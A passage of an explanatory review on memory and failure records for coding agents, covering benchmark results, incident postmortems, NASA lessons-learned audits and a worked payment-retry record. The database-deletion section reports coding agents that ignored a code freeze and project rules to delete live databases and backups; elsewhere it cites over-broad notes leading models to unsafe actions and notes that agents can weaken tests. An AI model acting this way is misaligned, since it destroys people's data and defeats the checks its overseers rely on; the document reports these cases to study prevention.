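Whether memory raises the overall resolution rate depends on how often the agent would fail without it. With the longer repository history, the five systems had an average net gain of 4.7 percentage points on usually failed tasks (11.7 − 7.0) and a net loss of 0.6 points on usually solved ones (2.6 − 3.2). If *p* is the share of tasks that the agent usually fails, memory changes the overall rate by 4.7*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above 0.6/5.3, or about 11%.

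In the benchmark, 39% of the tasks were usually failed, so the same averages imply an overall gain of about 1.4 points. An agent that usually failed only 5% of its tasks would lose about a third of a point if the rates of rescue and harm stayed the same. Those rates may well change, because a stronger agent fails on different tasks.

The averages also hide large differences between the systems:

| Memory system | Net change on usually failed tasks (percentage points) | Net change on usually solved tasks (percentage points) | Share of usually failed tasks needed to break even |
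|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Mem | +7.3 | +2.7 | none, since it gains on both |
| A-Mem | +6.3 | −0.6 | 9% |
| Mem0 | +5.8 | −2.6 | 31% |
| Supermemory | +4.0 | −2.7 | 40% |
| MemOS | 0.0 | 0.0 | no net effect |

The figures for tasks the agent usually solves are the weakest part of this calculation. Across 50 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 141 of 150 runs without memory and an average of 140 with it. The 11% threshold therefore depends on a difference of one run. If the true loss were 2 points, the threshold would be about 30%, and if there were no loss, memory would be worth using for any mix of tasks. A team can reasonably conclude that memory is more promising for work its agent often gets wrong, but 11% is too uncertain to use as a rule.

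The calculation also makes the two benchmarks' results look less contradictory. Mem0 gained 5.8 points on the tasks that the agent usually failed, but this shrinks to less than one point across all 344 tasks. The remaining difference may come from how the agent received its notes. *VibeMemBench* supplied one record before the agent started, whereas the systems in *MemDev-Bench* worked through Claude Code and mostly let the agent search for more as it worked.

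### How earlier solutions mislead an agent

Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts of failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh runs without memory. They counted a failure against memory only if a remembered item had visibly shaped the mistaken decision or edit. They found 115 such cases across the five systems and sorted them into four types, which can overlap:

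- **Compatibility mismatch:** the agent relies on a memory whose assumptions do not hold for the new task.
- **Misapplied transfer:** it applies an earlier solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage of a process.
- **Scope expansion:** it extends an earlier solution beyond what the new task requires.
- **Failure to revise:** it keeps an edit that memory suggested although the evidence now speaks against it.

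Suppose the Texas agent remembered only that a relative path had solved Monday's problem. It might then use a relative path in a script that runs from a different folder, where the path points to the wrong place. That would be a compatibility mismatch, which was most frequent when the agent had only related history. A closely related record can look convincing enough that the agent does not check the one condition that has changed.

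Misapplied transfer was the most common type of failure with every kind of history. It often happened after the agent had found the right files, so better search would not have prevented those cases. Failure to revise was the rarest type, though it was more frequent with longer histories. In all four types, the agent treated a memory as the solution when it should have treated it as a suggestion to test.

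A team that judges memory only by whether tests pass can also miss some of the damage, such as duplicated code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of connected requirements in real repositories and compared three ways of showing them their own earlier work. The resolution rates were nearly the same, at 27.7% to 30.4%. But the measured rate of duplicated code was 46.7% when agents saw only the interfaces of their earlier code and 70.7% when they saw all of it. Agents that saw the full source tended to rewrite logic they could have imported.

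### Lessons matched to the stage of the work

The most encouraging result comes from a design that looks for similar stages of work rather than similar tasks. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into four stages: analysing the problem, reproducing it, editing the code and verifying the result. After each stage, the model judges how it went and writes a lesson, either a pattern to repeat or a mistake to avoid. When the agent begins a new stage, it receives the closest lesson from earlier stages of the same kind.

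They tested this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per model:

| Model | No memory | Lessons from whole tasks | Lessons from stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3% | 37.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2% | 51.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 63.5% | 63.3% | 65.8% |

The average gain over no memory was 4.7 percentage points. Part of that gain could have come from making the agent work in stages, so Shen and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the stages but no lessons. That raised its score by 1.0 point, compared with 3.9 for the full method. Searching all lessons regardless of stage raised it by 1.6 points. In one run they examined more closely, memory didn't help over the first 200 tasks, and almost all of the gain came in the last 200, which is consistent with the agent needing time to build up useful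 lessons.

These results are consistent, and the controls make them fairly convincing, but they are weaker evidence that a particular repository's past helps. The tasks came from a dozen projects in random order, so an agent could learn from a fix that the project made years after the bug it was working on. The lessons also leave out file names and other local details. One lesson was to check whether the code defines the reversed operation when multiplication works in one order but not the other, which is good advice for almost any Python project. The gain was smallest for the strongest of the four models, and all four date from 2025.

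Shen and colleagues also tried storing raw transcripts, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by only 1.2 points. The file paths and commands in a transcript can be what an agent needs when it returns to the same code, but they are mostly clutter when they come from another project. This may explain the apparent conflict with the savings that Chen and colleagues found.

Both studies use SWE-bench Verified, which draws on well-known public projects whose issues and fixes models may have seen during training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) checks for this by revealing an issue to a model piece by piece, without access to the code, and looking for correct details the model has not yet been given. A model that already knows a fix has less to gain from a memory, or it may need only a small hint to recall the rest. A memory could therefore help more or less on private code than it did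 in these studies.

### Raw history and ordinary documentation

Rewriting the past into notes also takes work, which is only worthwhile if the notes improve results. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems with a simpler method that searches the raw history and shows the model the best matches. A memory system's benefit is the set of questions that only it gets right, and its tax is the set that only the simple search gets right. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, all 11 systems scored below a two-round version of the simple search with each of three models. On two other conversation tests, a few scored up to 3.9 percentage points higher.

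Much of the loss occurred because the notes dropped details or reworded them so that searches missed them. Letting the systems search the original text as well recovered a good part of the loss. SimpleMem, for example, rose from 73.6% to 82.8% on LongMemEval with one of the models.

Coding is a small part of this study. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% of 148 short Python problems without memory, and 21.6% when a simple search gave it the raw transcripts of two similar past problems. The four memory methods scored between 11.5% and 20.3%, so the best of them solved two fewer problems than the simple search. The study is a good reason to include a simple search in any comparison, but it is weak evidence about shared codebases because none of the problems involved a repository.

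Records of past work may help even less when a repository is well documented. After many months of testing, theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reported "zero performance benefit" from letting coding agents search their old transcripts. The author's company had built a product around this idea and expected it to work. Its agents already write detailed commit messages, pull request descriptions and documentation, and are told to consult them before changing code, so searching the transcripts mostly returned information the agents had already read or had decided not to write down.

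The post gives no figures for these tests, and the company still sells tools for agents. But its explanation is plausible, and it points to a limitation of *MemDev-Bench*, where the agent without memory could not read the commit history. Some of the benefit measured there might disappear in a project with good ordinary records, such as a clear commit history.

The same team uses software to propose weekly changes to its agents' instructions, based on recent pull requests and messages, and people accept fewer than 20% of the proposals. This low acceptance rate suggests that lessons need review before every agent receives them. According to theahura, the other 80% would have made the agents worse, but reviewers may have rejected some because they were unnecessary.

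### Few of these records describe failures

Most of these experiments mix lessons from successes with lessons from failures, or leave failures out, so they provide only indirect evidence about failure records. By default, *VibeMemBench* built its selected lessons from earlier tasks that the agent had solved. Shen and colleagues used both kinds of lessons but did not report their effects separately.

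*MemDev-Bench* includes rejected pull requests, which make up 12.9% of the earlier tasks in the part that Chen and colleagues tested. All of them are labeled "unrelated" because the researchers counted only merged pull requests as related, reasoning that accepted changes offer more reliable experience. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether knowing about a rejected fix helps an agent avoid proposing it again.

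Some memory systems also discard failures by design. Chen and colleagues give an example from a session on xarray, a Python library for labelled data. The agent added an option for keeping metadata such as units, but its first version deleted the metadata by default. The agent corrected the mistake after a test failed. Mem0's instructions for taking notes exclude passing exploration and proposals that nobody accepted, so its example note contains only the final rule. Claude-Mem can store the loss of metadata, the fix and the successful test as separate observations. It also had the best results with the longer histories, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute those results to this feature.

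A note about a failed attempt can do harm if it leaves out that the attempt failed. On another aiohttp task in *VibeMemBench*, SimpleMem supplied one line about an earlier edit that had mistakenly wrapped a read operation in a broad error handler. The selected lesson for the task explicitly warned against this edit, but SimpleMem's line did not. Kimi K2.7 Code used the line only to find the relevant area, repaired a different file and went from one success in four runs to four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the bad edit almost word for word and went from two successes to none.

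## What incident management teaches about recording failure

Engineers who run large online services were writing up their failures long before coding agents existed. In their terms, an incident is an event that interrupts or degrades a service, and a postmortem is the written analysis that follows. Unlike most of the memory systems tested so far, postmortems deal specifically with failures. Organisations have kept postmortems and similar records long enough to show what tends to go wrong with them.

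### How Google writes a postmortem

The best-known procedure comes from the chapter *Postmortem Culture* in Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. It starts with deciding whether to write a postmortem. Because writing one takes time, teams agree in advance which events require it. Common triggers are downtime above a set threshold, any data loss, a release that an engineer had to roll back, and a problem that monitoring missed. Anyone affected by an event can also ask for a postmortem.

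Google's incident software collects evidence by copying a timeline, chat logs and a list of affected services into a template. The people involved work out what triggered the incident, which causes contributed to it and how badly it affected users.

The companion workbook's chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, uses a real outage as its example. Google was retiring a rack of servers. Its software erased their disks, but a later step failed. Engineers reran the process to find the fault. This time the list of machines to erase was empty because the first run had already erased them. A bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter", so it sent every machine of that type worldwide to be erased. Users noticed only slightly slower responses, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

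After the analysis, the authors list follow-up actions. Each one should have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can check, such as a new alert that fires when too many machines disappear at once. The workbook's example of a bad action is to "make humans less error-prone." Some companies also set deadlines. PagerDuty's *Accountability* gives engineers 15 days to complete high-priority actions after the most severe incidents and 30 days after incidents one level less severe.

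Senior engineers review the draft postmortem to check that the data is complete, the analysis is deep enough and the actions have the right priority. Google then shares the postmortem as widely as it can inside the company and stores it in a searchable database. The workbook's example of a good postmortem circulated within a week of the incident, while people still remembered the details.

Three years after the disk erasure, Google had a similar incident. According to the workbook, the follow-up actions from the first incident made the second much smaller. This is evidence for changing the software after a failure, and only indirectly for writing the postmortem. Google also credits postmortems with reducing its outages overall, but neither chapter gives figures.

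### Blame and root causes

Google's postmortems are blameless. They describe what people did, on the assumption that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information available. The main reason is that people who expect punishment hide what happened, and the team loses evidence it needs. Blamelessness also helps the team focus on why a mistake looked reasonable at the time, which often leads to something they can change.

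Google's template still asks for root causes. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, criticised the idea of a root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Complex systems have many safeguards, so a serious accident usually requires several faults at once, none sufficient alone. Cook argued that naming a single root cause satisfies a wish to blame something specific and misdescribes how the failure happened.

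The disk erasure fits this criticism. The second run would have done little damage if the software had treated an empty list as "no machines", or if a stricter rate limit had stopped it early. A record that mentions only the empty-list bug would leave the weak rate limit in place for the next bug. A short label for the cause is still useful for searching and counting incidents, as long as the record also lists the other conditions.

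### Decision records and rejected ideas

Many failed attempts never reach production, so no incident follows and nobody writes a postmortem. Software projects have other ways to record these.

Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a page or two, kept in the repository, with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard was concerned about newcomers who find a puzzling decision without the reasons for it and can only accept or change it blindly. A coding agent is in that position at the start of every session. Nygard's format has no separate place for the alternatives a team rejected, although many later templates add one.

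Python's developers record alternatives more systematically. Anyone who wants to change the language writes a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), and the guidelines ask for a "Rejected Ideas" section, partly to stop people from raising the same ideas again. PEP 584, for example, introduced an operator that merges two dictionaries, which are tables of keys and values. One rejected idea was to raise an error whenever both dictionaries contained the same key. The PEP explains that programmers would then have to guard every use of the operator against that error. Another was to keep the first dictionary's value for a shared key instead of the second's, which programmers can already do by swapping the dictionaries.

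Each entry needs only an idea and the reason against it. The author also has a motive to write it, because a proposal that answers the obvious objections is easier to accept. A maintainer who closes a pull request has no such motive, which may be one reason so many rejections go unexplained.

### NASA's unread lessons

Writing a lesson down does not mean that anyone will read it. NASA has run a central database of lessons from its projects since the 1990s, and for years it told project managers to consult the database and add to it. Two audits, ten years apart, found that many did neither.

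The US Government Accountability Office, in *NASA* (2002), surveyed all 192 of the agency's programme and project managers and received 115 usable replies. Before the survey, 27% of respondents did not know that NASA had a database of lessons from past projects. In the previous two years, 43% had submitted nothing to it, and 58% said NASA's processes did not let them find the right lessons at the right time. The database held more than 900 lessons, and one official said reviewing them took about two weeks. NASA did not check whether old entries still applied. Managers learned mainly from project reviews and talking to colleagues.

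The survey also supports Google's reasoning about blame. One manager wrote that people "are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up", and others said they were reluctant to share negative lessons because they might look like bad managers.

GAO gives an example of a lesson that NASA learned and then ignored. NASA learned from the failure of the Mars Observer mission that a spacecraft should transmit data about its condition during critical moments. Seven years later, it designed the $113 million Mars Polar Lander without any way to do this during descent, and the lander was lost in December 1999. The missing data did not cause the loss, but without it investigators could identify only a probable cause, which was that false signals from the unfolding legs made the software shut down the engines too early.

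The second audit was the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Of 28 managers of recent missions, 16 had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. NASA had improved the search function after the first audit. But since 2007 it had no longer explicitly required managers to use the system, and it had asked for lessons only at the end of a project. Managers described the database as outdated, hard to use and irrelevant to their work.

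Centers with more funding did not always contribute more lessons. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed 35 lessons with $70,000 of funding, while the Glenn Research Center contributed five with about $470,000. Some of Glenn's money paid for other work. Neither audit shows how many failures the lessons prevented, and GAO noted that NASA did not track whether projects applied them.

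*Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports similar habits among ten software engineers interviewed at a national space research centre. All ten said that the same kinds of failures kept recurring. The centre had wikis for lessons, but most engineers barely knew about them and asked one experienced colleague instead. "We study the problem in order to fix the problem," one explained, adding that the aim was not to gain knowledge from it. The sample is small and includes two of the study's co-authors, but five interviews at other organisations produced largely similar findings.

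### Incidents that return before the fix

Cloud services provide better evidence on how often failures recur, and how soon. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) examined 653 incidents from one year of a Microsoft email service. Engineers had assigned each incident to a category of root cause. The category was new in 163 cases (25%) and had been seen before in the rest. Of the recurring incidents, 93.8% reappeared within 20 days. Invalid customer settings, for instance, caused 11 incidents in 15 days.

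Two incidents in the same category can still have little in common. The study's code regression category covered 15 incidents, and its cause was described only as a bug in the code, so the record of one such bug may be useless for the next. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) used a stricter measure, scoring how relevant past incidents were to each new one. Only 18.8% of incidents had a highly relevant precedent (a score above 0.8), while 10.7% had no relevant precedent (below 0.2). The other 70% or so were in between, where an old record could either help or mislead.

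Permanent fixes often take much longer than 20 days. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) studied 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The reports listed 1,362 follow-up actions, of which 30% had no link to a tracked task or code change. Of the 810 tasks the researchers could follow, engineers had completed 72.6%, abandoned 10.9% and left the rest open.

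That completion rate is higher than the 61.6% for a sample of Wikimedia's other tasks, mainly because fewer of the follow-up tasks were duplicates or invalid. But the median follow-up task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 days for other tasks, and a quarter of the follow-up tasks took at least 447 days. These figures leave out tasks that were still open, so the real delays are longer. Apart from a few emergencies, higher-priority tasks did not close noticeably faster.

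If incidents at Wikimedia recurred as quickly as those at Microsoft, most repeats would happen before the typical fix was ready. The comparison is rough because the two organisations are very different, but it suggests that a failure record is most useful in the weeks between the failure and the permanent fix, when it can warn people and agents about a problem that still exists. After the fix, the record may be unnecessary or even wrong.

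A fix can also be too narrow. *X.js* (2026) studied security advisories for packages that run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Almost half of the advisories from 2026 concerned a type of vulnerability that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. The earlier patches blocked the original attacks. One package, openclaw, accounted for 50 of the repeats, but the share for 2026 is still 34% without it. More intensive searching for flaws probably explains part of the increase. Even so, a record that describes only the original attack would give a developer little warning of similar ones.

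### When a coding agent deletes the database

The best-known incidents involving coding agents have first-hand accounts, but these are much less thorough than a Google postmortem. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it. Lemkin described the incident in a series of social media posts, which Fortune (2025) reported. The project was under a code freeze, a ban on changes to the live system, but the agent's permissions still allowed them.

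Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with three changes. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, added a mode in which the agent can only plan, and improved the function for restoring earlier versions. All three limit the damage when an agent ignores or misunderstands an instruction.

Other users lost data in similar ways. In March 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reported on Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who had been using Claude Code to update a website. The next month, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* draws on a post that the founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote the day after. A single command to the cloud provider, Railway, removed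 the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

"The agent went rogue" would be a poor root cause for the PocketOS incident. The project's written rules already prohibited such actions, and the agent quoted them when asked to explain itself. Railway's access keys were not limited to one environment, so a key meant for a minor job could delete live data. Railway also stored backups on the same volume as the original data. Crane could record these two conditions at Railway, but only Railway could change them.

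### What carries over to coding agents

Agents remove some of the obstacles that NASA faced. An agent can read 900 lessons in minutes and draft a new one without taking an engineer away from other work. Reading matters most for the many lessons that lead to no change in the system. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) identified 50 lessons in incident reports and found a follow-up action for only 29. Some of the others were apparently meant to inform later decisions, which they can do only if someone reads or remembers them.

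But NASA's managers also complained about having to search through irrelevant lessons, and too much history can hinder agents too, as full transcripts did in *MemDev-Bench*. So a team should still decide in advance which failures to record, as Google does. Software can automatically detect some events that could trigger a record, such as a reverted change or a rolled-back release.

Follow-up actions are harder to hand over. An agent's session may end within an hour, while the median follow-up task at Wikimedia stayed open for 68 days. An agent could do much of the editing, since more than half of Wikimedia's post-incident changes were to its server configuration, and their median size was six lines. However, Pope and Sillito found that engineers were often still investigating the system and deciding what to change after the postmortem was finished. Somebody has to make those decisions and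 notice when the work stalls. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024) describes how, when nobody has this responsibility for banks' older computer systems, teams apply temporary fixes to restore service and the underlying problem remains. Each follow-up action from an agent's failure needs a named person as its owner, even if an agent does the work.

The blameless rule applies only partly to agents. An agent has no career to protect, so a promise not to punish it is unlikely to make its account more accurate. The rule is still worth keeping for the people around the agent, who do have careers. An engineer who gave an agent the key to a live database may prefer a report that blames the agent, and the team then learns nothing about the key.

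The other half of the rule, asking what made the mistake possible, applies to agents as much as to people. Adding an instruction after each mistake is quick, and agents often comply. That may be enough for the wrong path in the Texas course's build command. PocketOS already had its instructions in place, so a useful follow-up there would be to remove the agent's ability to delete live data and to keep the backups somewhere else.

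## Writing a failure record that a later agent can use

Suppose an online shop loses orders because its connection to the payment provider sometimes times out. A coding agent puts the payment request in a loop that tries up to three times. A reviewer rejects the change because some customers would pay twice, and somebody adds "Do not use retries" to the project's notes.

The shop is invented, but real payment systems have this problem. *Advanced error handling*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, explains that a connection can close before the reply arrives, and that reconnecting does not reveal whether the request succeeded. If the provider had already charged the card, the agent's loop charges it again. Stripe still recommends retrying, but with a label called an idempotency key that stays the same on every try, so that Stripe can recognise the repeat. The agent's loop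 created a new key each time. A later agent that follows the note would therefore avoid the correct fix along with the faulty one.

### Which failures deserve a record

Most failures inside a session, such as a mistyped command, are not worth recording. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) suggests leaving out any rule for OpenAI's review agent whose removal would not change the review. The same test suits failure records. Srikanth advises teams to start with requirements that are consequential, hard to see in the code and familiar to reviewers from repeated explanations. The payment loop meets at least the first two conditions, and another agent could easily write it again.

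Removed code is also worth recording, because a later agent can mistake its absence for a gap. The blog post *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* lists things agents tend to bring back, including duplicate helper functions, libraries the team has abandoned and unreliable tests. Agents also remove odd-looking checks that exist for one customer's data. The post gives no counts, but its examples are plausible.

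A team with a backlog of failures can begin with a sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading the twenty most recent failed runs from the request to the end state and noting the first failure that materially changed each run's course. Inconclusive attempts can also be worth keeping. In *AgentX* (2026), where agents test changes to a recommendation service, such attempts are stored with a cause, such as a lack of statistical significance. The record should let a later agent distinguish an inconclusive attempt from a clear failure.

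### Who writes it, and from what evidence

The agent that made the attempt can write the record with the least effort. *Lore* relies on this for its commit messages, since the agent still has the rejected alternatives and constraints in its context when it commits.

But agents tend to write notes that are too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models minor clean-up jobs in which the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. Of the 599 notes the models wrote afterwards, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without memory. Transcripts of the same sessions also led to unsafe actions, though usually less often. These notes were about permissions, but a failure record such as "Do not use retries" is also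 too broad if it leaves out the conditions under which retries failed.

Wang has a separate agent, the curator, write the record. After an attempt ends, the curator reads the code, output and any reasoning notes, and condenses them into one record. The idea is that a curator working from finished material is less exposed to the first agent's belief that it nearly succeeded. This is plausible, but Wang does not compare the curator's records with ones the first agent wrote itself. In the ScienceAgentBench tests, the curator used about 19,000 of the 53,000 tokens spent on a typical task with one record, so using a curator makes most sense when several later sessions will use the record.

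Most of the rejections that Nakashima and colleagues studied had no explanation, and a curator cannot recover a reason that the reviewer never gave. The best time to ask for the reason is when the reviewer closes the pull request. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that whoever makes a decision should record their reasons at the time, because readers cannot distinguish a later account from a rationalisation. An agent can draft the explanation and the reviewer can correct it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* goes further and calls for a named person to sign any causal finding that changes the remedy or who is accountable.

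Even a careful author may misread the evidence, because a run usually ends with a single verdict, success or failure, which does not show which of its actions was responsible. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 runs in which agents with memory failed tasks that they had solved three times without it. A model judging these runs traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the item was wrong. For example, one stored rule for a household game was that a task ended once an object was beside a lit lamp, although the run behind the rule contradicted it.

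Their remedy is to link each lesson to a summary of the run and to the full transcript. The agent should open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. The tasks were games, app use and customer service, not work on repositories. The agents with links were also told to check doubtful lessons, so the rise from 87.0 to 90.2 is the combined effect of the links and that instruction.

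For code, the evidence can be a commit, a test log and a review comment. GitHub (2026) similarly stores its Copilot agent's memories with references to the lines of code that support them. Because coding tools may delete old transcripts, the record should also contain the few lines of output that matter most.

### Wang's fields and the adopt-or-reject rule

Each of Wang's records describes one finished attempt. It gives the route the agent tried, the observation, the reason for the failure and a recommended alternative. The curator must also classify the failure by choosing from fixed lists:

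| Field | Permitted values | Possible entry for the payment loop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | implementation, communication, method (for physics, also hypothesis or measurement) | implementation |
| Scope | local, limited to certain conditions, general | limited to certain conditions |
| Degree | contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, caused by an artefact, overclaimed | contradicted |
| Action | try the route again, change the method, narrow the claim, abandon the route | try the route again |
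| Risk | low (omission), medium (drift), high (false progress) | high |

The entries in the last column involve judgement, because the curator has to define the approach before it can classify the failure. If the approach is to retry payments, the layer is "implementation", because the agent only created the key in the wrong place. If the approach is to retry with new keys, the method itself is at fault.

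*SearchOS-V1* (2026), which describes a team of agents that search for information, adds a count of how often a failure recurs. A higher count strengthens the warning not to try again. This is sensible when a website won't load, but riskier for code. If ten agents write the same faulty loop for retrying payments, the repeated failures add no new evidence that retrying payments is a bad approach.

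Fixed fields also cannot guarantee useful content. Brandes tested an automatic check on a format for decision records. It rejected every record that lacked a required field, but accepted one whose claim, rule and limits were all empty. A false record can pass every such check, so somebody still has to compare the text with the evidence.

The next agent must also adopt or reject the records in the store before proposing an experiment, and give a reason that refers to the specific failure. An agent adding retries to a page that only reads an order's status could reject the payment record, because reading the status twice doesn't charge anyone. A reviewer who reads the reason can spot a misapplied record before the agent acts on it. Wang did not test this rule separately, and a written reason does not prove that the record guided the agent's choice. The rule is also laborious to follow when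 the store is large.

### The physics case study

Wang then tested whether the records help with new problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs to simulate a water-like current interacting with a wave. In the first stage, agents ran difficult simulations of this system and of simpler ones. These runs produced 43 records of failures and 15 of successes. In the second stage, agents had up to three rounds for each of three new tasks. They used simulations to study whether a solitary wave remains stable, how a wave packet splits into several waves, and what happens when a step-like front meets a solitary wave.

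Without records, the agents solved none of the three tasks. They solved one with the records of successes, and all three with the records of failures. They also solved all three when they had both kinds.

A failure record helped in the task with the step-like front, where the first simulation became unstable. According to the record, a smoothing setting suitable for smooth waves was far too weak for such a front. The record also included a setting that worked. The agent changed only that part of its program, rejected two alternatives that the records ruled out, and succeeded in the second round.

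Three tasks are very weak evidence. If each task were equally likely to go either way, all three would favour the failure records one time in eight. The comparison between failure and success records rests on only two tasks, and it is uneven because there were almost three times as many failure records and some of them contained working solutions. For example, the agent noted that the stored setting for the step-like front had passed on exactly the same starting conditions. The study supports writing records that explain where a method breaks and what works instead, but it does not show that failure records help more than success records.

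Results were mixed on four tasks on a related system. Agents solved none without records, two with the first system's records, and three with the related system's own records. With both sets, they also solved three, but failed one that they had solved with the first system's records alone. On another task, the first system's records led an agent to a method that was unsuitable because a sign in the equations was different.

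### Three claims of different strength

A good failure record distinguishes three claims: that this run failed, that this approach failed under certain conditions, and that this approach cannot work. For example, writing "Do not use retries" after one failed attempt turns that failure into a general ban.

To show that a run failed, the author needs to record the commit, the command and the output. In the payment example, a test uses a simulated provider that completes a €40 charge and then drops its reply. The agent's loop then charges the customer a second time. The author should also run the test on the code before the change, because if the test fails there too, its failure isn't evidence against the loop.

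To show which conditions cause a failure, an agent has to compare runs that differ in only one condition. If the loop charges twice with new keys but once when every try has the same key, the new keys are part of the cause. If it also charges once when the provider's reply arrives, so is the lost reply. Running the faulty loop another twenty times would add little, because each run would contain the same mistake.

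Failed runs alone cannot show that an approach will never work, because that claim also covers versions nobody has written yet. The claim needs an argument. For example, no retry loop can safely repeat a payment request without an idempotency key or a way to look up the first request. After a timeout, the program has the same information whether or not the charge went through, so it has to act the same way in both cases. Resending the request charges the customer twice if the first charge went through, and not resending leaves the order unpaid if it didn't. This argument no longer applies if the provider accepts idempotency keys, so the record should state that condition.

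Wang's three values for scope roughly correspond to these claims, but the format does not require stronger evidence for a "general" failure than for a "local" one. A team could add that requirement. Teams should also record maintainer rejections separately, because the rejected code may have worked.

Another safeguard is to test the lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a system that temporarily applies each lesson to three groups of tasks: ones it should help with, similar-looking ones where it might mislead, and ones the agent already solves. The system stores the lesson only if it helps enough in the first group and does little damage in the others. If the lesson fails only on a recognisable kind of task, the system narrows the conditions for applying it once and tests it again.

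In preliminary tests, broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and narrowing when the broad lessons applied fixed many of them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a simulated science lab, where a stored lesson recommended heat sources for every task that involved changing a substance's state, even though some of those tasks require freezing. The lesson "Do not use retries" would also be wrong for a request that only reads an order's status.

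Testing every lesson like this takes many extra runs. Tang and colleagues also worked with websites, apps and customer service, not repositories. The full procedure is probably worthwhile only for lessons that every agent will receive. The writer of a single record can at least name one similar case where the lesson does not apply.

### The payment record, rewritten

A better record of the rejected fix might look like this:

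| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Do not retry a charge with a new idempotency key. This does not rule out retries with the original key or retries of requests that only read data. |
| Safe path | Create one key per order, save it before the first request and send it with every retry. After 24 hours without a result, stop and check with the provider. |
| Attempt | Commit `7c41e9b` in pull request 812, closed on 12 October 2026. After a timeout, the code sends the charge up to twice more, with a new key each time. |
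| Result | `test_lost_reply_charges_once` finds two €40 charges instead of one. The test passes on the earlier code. |
| Conditions | The provider completes the charge, but its reply never arrives. The test finds one charge if the reply arrives or if every try has the same key. |
| Rejected by | Jana Novak, payments maintainer, because customers could pay twice. |
| Reopen if | The provider can recognise a repeated charge without a key, or the shop changes provider. |
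| Evidence | Links to the test log, the review comment and the transcript. |

The 24-hour limit comes from Stripe, which may remove keys after that time and treats a reused key as a new request once the original is gone. A retry the next day could therefore charge the customer again even with the right key, so the record would be misleading without the limit.

The conclusion and the safe path come first because many agents will need only those. In *VibeMemBench*, the records memory systems gave agents averaged 65 lines, while the hand-picked lessons had four fields. Deleting random parts of the long records recovered about as much performance as deleting text that resembled instructions, which suggests that much of the harm came from the records' length.

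Some failures need a much shorter record than this. Mishra-Sharma's sample entry about the unsuitable numerical solver gives the attempt, the reason it failed and the alternative in two short sentences. That is enough for a choice that a later agent can easily test again, but not for a choice that could charge customers twice.

### When a test is better than a text

A lesson can take forms other than a record, including two that run automatically. A regression test fails if an old bug returns. An automated rule forbids a pattern in code and is often part of a linter, a program that searches code for such patterns.

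| Form | What it would contain for the payment loop | How it reaches the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | The simulated lost reply | Fails when the bug returns | Does not explain the decision, and an agent can weaken it |
| Automated rule | A ban on creating keys inside a retry loop | Reports an error when it finds the pattern | Misses the same bug in another form |
| Code comment | Why the key belongs to the order | Appears when the agent opens the file | May become wrong when the code changes |
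| Decision record | Why the shop retries payments with saved keys, and what it rejected | The agent has to look for it | Easy to miss in a small repair |
| Memory entry | The record above, or its first two rows | A memory system or search supplies it | The agent may not receive it or may misapply it |

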